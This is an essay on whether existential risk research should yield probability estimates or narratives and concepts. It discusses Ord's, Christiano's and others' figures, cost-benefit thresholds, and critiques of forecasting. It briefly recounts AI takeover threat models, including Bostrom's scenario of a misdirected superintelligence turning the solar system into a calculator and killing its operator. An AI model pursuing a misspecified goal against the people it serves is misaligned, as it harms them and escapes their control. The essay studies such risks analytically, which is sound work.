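# Whether existential risk research should aim at probability estimates or at narratives and ideas about catastrophe

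## What existential risk research produces and whom it serves

Existential risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and the loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers, physicists, ecologists, lawyers and computer scientists work on the subject, and they disagree about what it should produce. Some want probabilities, so that governments and donors can compare dangers and decide how much to spend on each. Others doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of events that have never happened. They think researchers do more good by describing how a catastrophe might unfold and giving people concepts and stories to think with.

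People who say that an existential catastrophe is possible express the risk in different ways. In *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of the dangers facing humanity, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, described the risk in words, telling the audience at a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a short scenario with no probability attached. Engineers build a machine far more intelligent than any human and mistakenly give it the wrong goal. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system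 into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Beard and Torres (2024) quote the passage in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The same 2002 paper contains the definition that most researchers still start from. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of this definition, humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for instance if civilisation collapsed and could never rebuild.

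A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Researchers differ on how severe the harm must be. Among the definitions that Beard and Torres collect, one requires only serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, while another requires the death of roughly 10% of the world's population or comparable damage. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, treat existential risks as an especially severe kind of global catastrophic risk. The difference is whether humanity could recover. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

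These definitions determine which outcomes a probability estimate covers. Ord's one in six includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, so it is not an estimate that everyone will die, though it is easily misread as one. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require anyone to die. A takeover that everyone survived could still be an existential catastrophe because humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.

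### Two notions of probability

On the frequency-based view, a probability is a fact about how often something happens. Geologists can count the very large volcanic eruptions in the rock record and divide by the number of years it covers to get an annual rate. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, classify this as an objective probability, though not always a precise one. The method needs past cases, and humans have never gone extinct, so anyone who uses the eruption rate to estimate extinction risk must also judge what an eruption would do.

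On the subjective view, a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. Ord's one in six is of this kind: it is a personal best guess, which Ord offers as a guide to the right order of magnitude. People who hold such beliefs are supposed to revise them by Bayes' theorem, which in its usual form reads

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here H is a hypothesis, E is new evidence, P(H) is the degree of belief in H before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the degree of belief after it. Ord puts the existential risk from AI this century at one in ten, and remarks that a sceptic who says one in 100 is not so far away in terms of evidence. The sceptic's odds are 1 to 99. If the sceptic then learns something ten times as likely to be observed when catastrophe is coming as when it is not, the odds become 10 to 99, or about 9%, which is close to Ord's estimate.

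Bayes' theorem only revises an existing belief. Rowe and Beard point out that a researcher with no prior information has to get the starting probability from somewhere else, and for unprecedented events that starting probability may largely determine the result. They report that almost all scholars of existential risk accept subjective probabilities anyway, because frequency data are so limited. Some policymakers do not, particularly in public health, where the frequency-based view is more common, and they may regard the researchers' estimates as guesswork.

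### Estimates, rankings, concepts, scenarios and stories

Estimates vary in precision. Some are single figures, such as one chance in 10 million each year of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. Others are ranges. Barrett and colleagues, cited by Rowe and Beard, put the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. If the annual risk stayed constant for a century, the low end would amount to about one chance in a thousand and the high end to near certainty. Other estimates are words with an agreed numerical meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability of 0–10%.

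Christiano gave no such key for "high risk", and an interviewer soon asked for one. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, a podcast published about a week after the lectures began, he said that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had also used numbers in Toronto. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes "something like a coin flip" for a takeover if developers took the fastest possible route, and "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that within a year AI has left people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. These figures can all be consistent, because they refer to different events or rest on different assumptions about what AI companies will do. But the qualifications are easily lost. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI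 board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes the full comparison in the text but gives only the 10% figure in the headline. Rowe and Beard had observed eight years earlier that journalists and policymakers turn loosely bounded estimates into single figures.

A ranking puts dangers in order, with or without numbers. Ord estimates that war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* makes the comparison that matters for priorities, which is that such wars contribute far more risk than asteroids, volcanoes and all other natural dangers combined. Christiano gave a ranking without a figure when he told the Toronto audience that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was an AI accident, as Gibbs reported in *AI accident is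 most likely reason you will die* (2026). Researchers can also rank catastrophes by their worst outcome and ignore likelihood. Rowe and Beard see an obvious problem with this, since likelihood often decides whether a danger is worth acting on. They also object that every route to extinction ties for first place.

Concepts divide the subject up so that people can see parts of it they had missed. In a 2018 paper, Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge classified global catastrophes by which critical systems fail, how the failure spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or contain it. Their scheme assigns no probabilities, but it shows that a supervolcano, an asteroid and a nuclear war could all starve people in the same way, by filling the upper atmosphere with debris that blocks sunlight, so one set of preparations for crop failure might serve against all three. Alexey Turchin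 and David Denkenberger built a colour-coded scale of severity and probability for policymakers. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh think the two approaches complement each other, with Avin's scheme serving analysis and the colour-coded scale serving communication.

A scenario describes a course of events that might happen, and researchers use it to explore consequences or test plans. Stories overlap with scenarios but are also written to please readers. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), which follows the sole survivor of a worldwide plague at the end of the twenty-first century, includes characters and grief that a planner would not need. Bostrom has warned of a "good-story bias" that makes catastrophes with good plots seem more likely than dull ones, and can make a dull but realistic danger seem far-fetched.

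In practice, estimates and scenarios depend on each other. Estimating the chance of "AI takeover" or "accidental nuclear war" requires some picture of what would count as one and how it might happen. It also requires assumptions about how people will behave. Rowe and Beard note that a high estimate may prompt people to reduce the danger, which would make the estimate wrong, so they read most published figures as assuming that efforts at prevention continue roughly as before. Scenarios, in turn, involve judgments of probability, because a researcher who publishes one implies that something like it is likely enough to deserve the reader's time. Bostrom's passage about the solar system becoming a calculator stands for a broad class of mistakes, and hardly anyone expects events to happen just as he described. A reader who wants to know how much to worry about that class still needs a probability,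 or at least a ranking.

### What people do with probability claims

Rowe and Beard distinguish several uses of probability claims, which require different degrees of accuracy. Someone weighing the costs and benefits of a particular measure needs an accurate probability estimate, because the expected benefit is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size and by the share of the risk that the measure removes. If the probability is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the expected benefit. Insurers are in this position. A policymaker choosing which danger to tackle first may only need to know that one catastrophe is more probable than another.

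People also use probabilities to coordinate, which requires an even lower standard. A provisional figure lets groups with different specialities work on their own parts of the problem, and it provides an answer for audiences who insist on numbers "whether they are appropriate or not", as Rowe and Beard put it. Agreement on an upper or lower bound can be enough. Ord argues that AI risk ought to be a global priority whether it is one in ten or one in 100, so people who disagree about which figure is right need not resolve that disagreement before acting.

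Rowe and Beard call a claim "in context" when it directly guides resources towards reducing a risk, and "out of context" when people use it to raise awareness, justify further research or set a discount rate (the rate at which economists mark down future benefits). A number produced to start a conversation may later be used in a budget calculation without anyone checking whether it is fit for that purpose. This danger is serious, given how weak the methods behind many published estimates are.

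Any product of the field can therefore be judged separately on its credibility, meaning its standing with scientists and other informed judges, and on its influence, meaning its traceable effect on policy, spending, public attitudes or culture. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees wrote that civilisation had perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres judge that the figure has little scientific or academic value, but credit it with drawing public and scholarly attention to the subject. Careful work can also be credible but have little influence. Rowe and Beard worry that a range as wide as 0.001% to 7% a year leads officials to conclude that nobody knows anything and that they can ignore the problem, when the upper bound is in itself a strong reason to pay attention.

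Ord's estimate made headlines, and the Australian politician Andrew Leigh mentioned it in a speech in Melbourne, according to ScienceAlert, which also discusses where the figure comes from and what it means. A mention in a speech is modest influence, well short of a change in spending. Part of the trouble is that scientists and politicians fear different errors. Claire Craig, in a paper that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduce, observes that politicians worry about failing to act when they should, whereas scientists may worry more about reporting a finding that does not hold up. Politicians may therefore welcome a rough estimate of catastrophic risk that scientists would find embarrassing.

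### How the field developed

Writers took up the subject before scientists did. Beard and Torres begin with Byron's poem "Darkness" (1816) and Shelley's novel, and say concerned scientists took over after 1945. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947. The *Bulletin* describes the clock's minutes to midnight as a metaphor, though they look like a measurement. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and others warned of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and destroy harvests. Most of this work dealt with one danger at a time.

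Beard and Torres date the unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide what followed into three waves. First-wave researchers were mostly transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, and they cared about extinction largely because it would mean losing an enormous future. They traced each danger from cause to catastrophe, and some also tried to estimate humanity's prospects by pure reasoning. In the "doomsday argument", for example, people regard themselves as a random sample of all the humans who will ever live. Because between 60 and 100 billion have lived so far, this assumption makes a final total of 200 billion much more probable than one of 100 trillion. The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that took shape after 2009 and tries to find out how to do the most good with the money and time available. The movement brought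 funding, new institutes and expected value theory, in which people weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. This requires probabilities, and expert surveys, simple models and individual best guesses became prominent in these years.

Researchers of the third wave, many of them from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, look less at single triggers and more at what makes societies fragile. They have mainly produced classifications and frameworks. The lawyer and philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, for example, complains that the field favours "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over slow and untidy ones such as the loss of topsoil or fresh water. The disagreement over whether to produce numbers or concepts roughly matches the divide between the second and third waves,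 though Beard and Torres warn that the waves overlap and that individual scholars move between them. Both place themselves in the third wave, which may affect how they judge the other two.

The field remains small. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched an open database for documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by shared references and discarded groups on unrelated topics, which left ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, and food security after a global disaster. Output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though some of these papers mention the terms only in passing. AI has the most papers, followed closely by climate change. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scientists have studied it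 for about as long as human-caused climate change.

Roughly six in ten of the publications come from American or British authors, about three-quarters of authors are men, and a few people write much of the work in some clusters. Governments have begun to read this research. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention a chapter on existential risk in the 2014 annual report of Britain's chief scientific adviser and a 2017 report sponsored by the Finnish government. Jehn and colleagues identify three works as the most prominent by citations and by the database's relevance score. One is *The Precipice*. The other two, Bostrom's 2002 paper and a 2008 volume he edited with Milan Ćirković, introduced the field's two central concepts.

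## Arguments for and against deciding by numbers

The basic argument for deciding by numbers is that public money is limited, so officials compare risks whenever they set a budget. A government that funds an asteroid survey and turns down vaccines has ranked the two dangers, even if nobody involved wrote down a probability. When officials state the probabilities and costs behind the comparison, other people can look for mistakes.

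### Cost-benefit analysis and break-even thresholds

Richard Posner, a US federal judge known for applying economics to law, made this argument at length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He examined asteroid impacts, runaway reactions in particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that Posner thought all four deserved more attention than they were getting and that cost-benefit analysis could help with each.

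Posner applied the method to a particle collider, which required putting a price on human extinction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute over collider safety, describes the calculation. Posner started from what people pay to avoid small risks of death and arrived at $50,000 per life, or $300 trillion for about six billion people. Posner then doubled the total to $600 trillion to allow for people not yet born. At this price, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine on Long Island that smashes atomic nuclei together, showed a net loss of $100 million.

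*The Black Hole Case* calls Posner's analysis fragile, and it is easy to see why. Posner admitted that the benefits of such research are difficult and perhaps impossible to price, and he could have used a very different value per life, since US agencies now use around $12 million for American lives. In Posner's defence, he meant his estimates to favour the collider, so if it failed even on those terms, more accurate estimates would strengthen the case against it.

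Break-even calculations use the same idea. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, and a programme to prevent it would cost $100 billion. Economists price safety measures with the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so that is the value of a statistical life. The programme is then worth its cost if

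reduction in probability ≥ $100 billion / (330 million × $10 million) ≈ 1/33,000.

The denominator is $3.3 quadrillion, roughly a hundred times what the US economy produces in a year. Nobody could pay that sum, but the programme doesn't require it. It costs each American about $300 and cuts that person's chance of dying by 1 in 33,000. People make similar trades when they pay extra for a safer car.

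A threshold like this illustrates Ord's point that people need not settle a disagreement about probability before acting. Someone who thinks the programme would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 and someone who thinks it would cut it by 1 in 10,000 should both fund it. They still need some idea of the risk, because a programme cannot remove more risk than there is. If it removes a tenth of the risk, the risk must be at least 1 in 3,300, or about 0.03%, for the money to be well spent.

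Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this reasoning to US policy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They calculate a combined risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade, from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war). They propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

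If five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

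Shulman and Thornley say that their risk estimates need not be perfectly accurate, since it often suffices that the risks "exceed some low value". On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 1 in 1,600. But their estimate that it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is itself a judgment. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine all the worlds compatible with present evidence, and they find it plausible that the package would avert a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. Someone who put the total risk for the decade at 1 in 10,000 could not agree, and nothing in the cost-benefit calculation would change that person's mind.

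One part of their case doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. They expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, which is an observed frequency, though from a small sample.

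Cost-benefit analysis also limits what governments should spend. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, think the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government acting on this premise would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this. An analysis based on what citizens are willing to pay would not justify such sacrifices.

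*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues the opposite, that cost-benefit analysis fails when the harm is ruin. Ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, which no finite benefit can outweigh. But this leaves no way to choose between two ruinous dangers. Nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid but might also make nuclear war more likely. If an asteroid impact and a nuclear war are both infinitely bad, officials cannot say which danger to accept.

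Finite values also raise problems, including how much to discount the future. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), which estimates the benefit of halving all human-made risks, uses a discount rate of zero in its main model so that every generation counts equally. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious rate of 7%, a life saved a century from now counts for less than 1/800 of a life saved today. Another problem is that large projects affect one another. Economists have found that a society facing five catastrophes may do best to avert only three, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own.

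### When a higher risk makes prevention less valuable

Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that, contrary to what most people would assume, a higher risk of extinction often does not make reducing that risk more valuable, if the value in question is that of humanity's long future.

Thorstad begins with a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is then

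V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if r is 20%, but almost a thousand times as much if r is 0.1%.

Now suppose that people cut the risk in the present century by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

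fr × v/r = fv.

The starting level of risk cancels out of the calculation, so halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, and neither is worth more than one century of human life. If people compare equal absolute cuts instead, a cut is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century of human life when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20%, because the people saved in the more dangerous world face the same high risk in every later century.

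Pessimists can still place a high value on reducing existential risk if they suppose that the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils" that a civilisation might pass through safely. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, greater spending on safety or the settlement of space would reduce the risk so far and so soon, but sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would do it.

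The result matters less for Shulman and Thornley, who estimate that about 80% of the American life-years their package would save belong to people alive today, who benefit whatever happens in later centuries. The result is a serious problem for anyone who argues both that extinction is very likely and that preventing it is astronomically valuable because the future is so long. A high risk, if it persists, makes the expected future short. This becomes clear only when someone puts figures on the two claims, which seem to support each other when stated in words.

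### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

All these calculations need a probability, or at least a bound on one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has one for AI that a government should use. They do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise, or to companies using forecasts privately. They find only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic that a particular estimate is right.

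One way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers, called the reference class, have had accidents. Forecasters have tried to find reference classes for extinction through AI, such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these has any bearing on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that every reference class is imperfect to some degree, but they think the ones for AI are so imperfect that the method no longer works.

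Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a theory. Among existential risks, only asteroids have a theory that allows this. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Using data from nuclear tests and some physics, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and no accepted theory covers either.

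That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the disagreement among participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median estimate of the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). They say the participants' written rationales contained much the same speculation as ordinary conversations about superintelligence.

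These objections matter mainly when governments use the numbers to justify policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, officials who want to stop companies from releasing AI models openly must give the people who would lose out a reason beyond a forecaster's 10% estimate.

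The argument needs this last step, because without it the weakness of the estimates would only be a reason to use them cautiously or to look for thresholds. The step also makes the argument apply more strongly to some policies than to others. Public spending on safety research takes money from taxpayers, but it does not forbid anyone to do anything, and governments routinely spend on uncertain projects.

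### What a track record can prove

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor try to rule out this defence with a calculation. It involves two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event whose true chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of getting the better score.

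The answer depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. G makes mistakes only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below the floor, and those mistakes have very little effect on G's score. If ε is the floor, 0.01, the average difference between the two forecasters' scores is of the order of ε² (about one in 10,000) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (about one in a million) under the Brier score.

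Luck has a much larger effect. Under either rule the variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For this standard deviation to fall below the difference between F and G, N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million forecasts) under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare dangers.

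That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same ones, they get identical scores on 99% of them, and luck affects the comparison much less. A similar calculation then shows that about 100,000 questions are needed under either rule, and only about 1,000 if every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. Collecting a thousand such questions would be laborious, but a forecasting organisation could do it. The reference class problem would remain, however, because accuracy about a thousand rare storms and bankruptcies would not show that a forecaster had any skill at predicting human extinction.

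Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure of the probability does best by reporting the mean of the plausible values, which can be far above the median. Suppose someone gives 60% weight to a risk of one in a million and 40% weight to a risk of one in ten. The median is one in a million, but the mean is 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people call a true belief. But 4% is the right figure for a cost-benefit analysis, because the expected loss depends on the mean.

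Their worry about who makes the forecasts is harder to dismiss. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, where concern about AI is common. If forecasters of extinction share a bias, they can't discover it by checking their predictions against results, as election forecasters could after a few elections.

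### Replies from forecasters and risk analysts

Defenders of forecasting have replied that people who refuse to give numbers still judge probabilities, but in vaguer terms. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and readers will differ about what "negligible" means.

Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise that estimate to one in 1,000 after a cyberattack in which AI helped to shut down the US power grid for a day. If the sceptic also gives such an attack a 1% chance, these beliefs contradict each other. Together, the last two figures imply an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Someone who had said only that the risk was negligible, and would be more worrying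 after an attack, might never have noticed the contradiction.

A further reply is that forecasts have been useful for other events without a clear reference class. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021. It rose to 45% by 28 January 2022 and to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspaper commentators contradicted one another in those weeks, and a reader would have struggled to combine their opinions into a single judgment. However, this is one success, about an event with some precedent, and the question was settled within three months. It is good evidence that forecasters can keep up with a developing crisis, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate the chance of extinction by 2100.

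Forecasters also say that people can earn trust on AI by correctly predicting its short-term progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects are worthwhile, but the two sides disagree about how much their accuracy proves. Someone who correctly predicts when AI will pass a test probably understands the pace of progress, but that is little evidence that they can predict whether people will keep control of very capable systems.

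In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) challenges the demand for justification, arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it needs to be before people take it seriously. Emergency room staff, for example, accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. On this view, the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to set the danger aside. Price accepts that the probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and that analysts have to extract them from experts' qualitative judgments. But Price regards this as normal in risk management, and holds that there is nothing better to work with when a choice cannot be avoided.

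Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that those who call for restrictions on freedom must justify the high estimates behind them, so they examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. Both positions make sense, given that Price most fears a catastrophe that people dismissed, while Narayanan and Kapoor most fear a government that restricts a useful technology for no good reason. Deciding which error is worse in a particular case requires estimating how likely each is, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to do without that kind of estimate.

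### Whether the objection undercuts its own conclusion

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates. A reader's comment under their essay objects that if nobody knows the risk, policies should help whether it is high or negligible. A government that adopts only measures that are worthwhile even if the danger is not real rules out every measure that is justified only if it is. This is a good policy if the danger is small and a terrible one if it is large, so uncertainty alone cannot justify it.

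Some of their other statements also imply probabilities. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which compares two unprecedented futures, neither of which has a reference class. They also say they would call a chance of doom techno-optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower than the 15% that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had described that way. That puts their threshold at around 0.015%.

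They have two defences. First, it may be easier to judge whether a policy raises or lowers a risk than to say how large the risk is, just as one can know that icy roads are more dangerous without knowing the accident rate. Second, their principle about public justification does not depend on any estimate. If the state may not coerce people on grounds they can reasonably reject, restrictions on AI are illegitimate until someone produces better evidence, even if the risk is high. This position is coherent, but it is a claim about political morality, and people who think governments may restrict dangerous activities based on contested expert judgment will not accept it.

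The break-even calculation helps to show when a disagreement about probability affects a decision. The $100 billion programme that would cut a risk to every American life by a tenth is worth its cost if the risk is above about 0.03%. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether policymakers believe the risk is 1% or 0.01%. For this programme, it determines whether the spending is justified, because the threshold lies between the two. The tournament medians of 3% and 0.38% are both above the threshold, so people who held either view could agree on the spending. Agreement is easier still on ordinary pandemics, because Shulman and Thornley reckon that spending on them pays for itself on historical frequencies alone. That spending therefore also meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard.

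Narayanan and Kapoor later compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want a broad set of defences and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected.

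Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test for it regularly to get early warnings. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Such testing fits their earlier preference for measuring progress over guessing at extinction. It is slightly at odds with their 2024 suggestion that little evidence could change anyone's mind about AI risk, because forecasters on both sides would have something new to consider if AI systems began to pass these tests. Kapoor and colleagues attach no probability of catastrophe to any of their four main theses.

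### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even when a good theory explains a risk, the estimate of its probability can be unreliable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a scientific report that calculates the chance of a disaster as one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and scientists sometimes make mistakes in their arguments.

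Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. If the disaster happens, it happens either with the argument sound or with the argument flawed, and never both, so the two probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

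The report supplies only P(X | A), which here is 10⁻⁹. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. High stakes do not guarantee accuracy either. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the actual yield was fifteen because they had left out a reaction involving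 one form of lithium.

Their main example is the particle collider. Some feared that RHIC might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists argued that the chance was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, because stars survive bombardment by cosmic rays. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give it about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The physicists had in fact overlooked that nobody can observe a universe in which their own planet has been destroyed, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was lower, at 10⁻¹² per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater than people thought.

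Physicists also had trouble judging what their bounds on the risk meant. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplies the bounds by the world's population to get expected deaths. Even a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years allows for 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from a second group allowed for 60,000. That group had first said similar bounds left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the claim after Kent's criticism. Both death figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower or zero.

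The best response to a possible flaw in an argument is another argument that does not share it. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started, physicists gave three reasons why it would not create a dangerous black hole. First, any black hole it made should evaporate. Second, if such black holes did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge. Similar charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. Third, if both of these arguments were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach but consider the safety case incomplete, because nobody had estimated the chance of disaster if all the arguments failed.

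They admit that there is very little basis for any such estimate, which limits the formula's usefulness. The formula corrects a calculated probability with two guesses, and for tiny risks the guesses determine the answer. For large risks, a small chance of error barely changes the result, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%. For AI, however, the chance that an argument is flawed is much higher than 1 in 1,000. If it is one half, then what the forecaster would believe without the argument gets half the weight in the final estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that a model cannot be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

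### Quantifying only where the basis is rigorous

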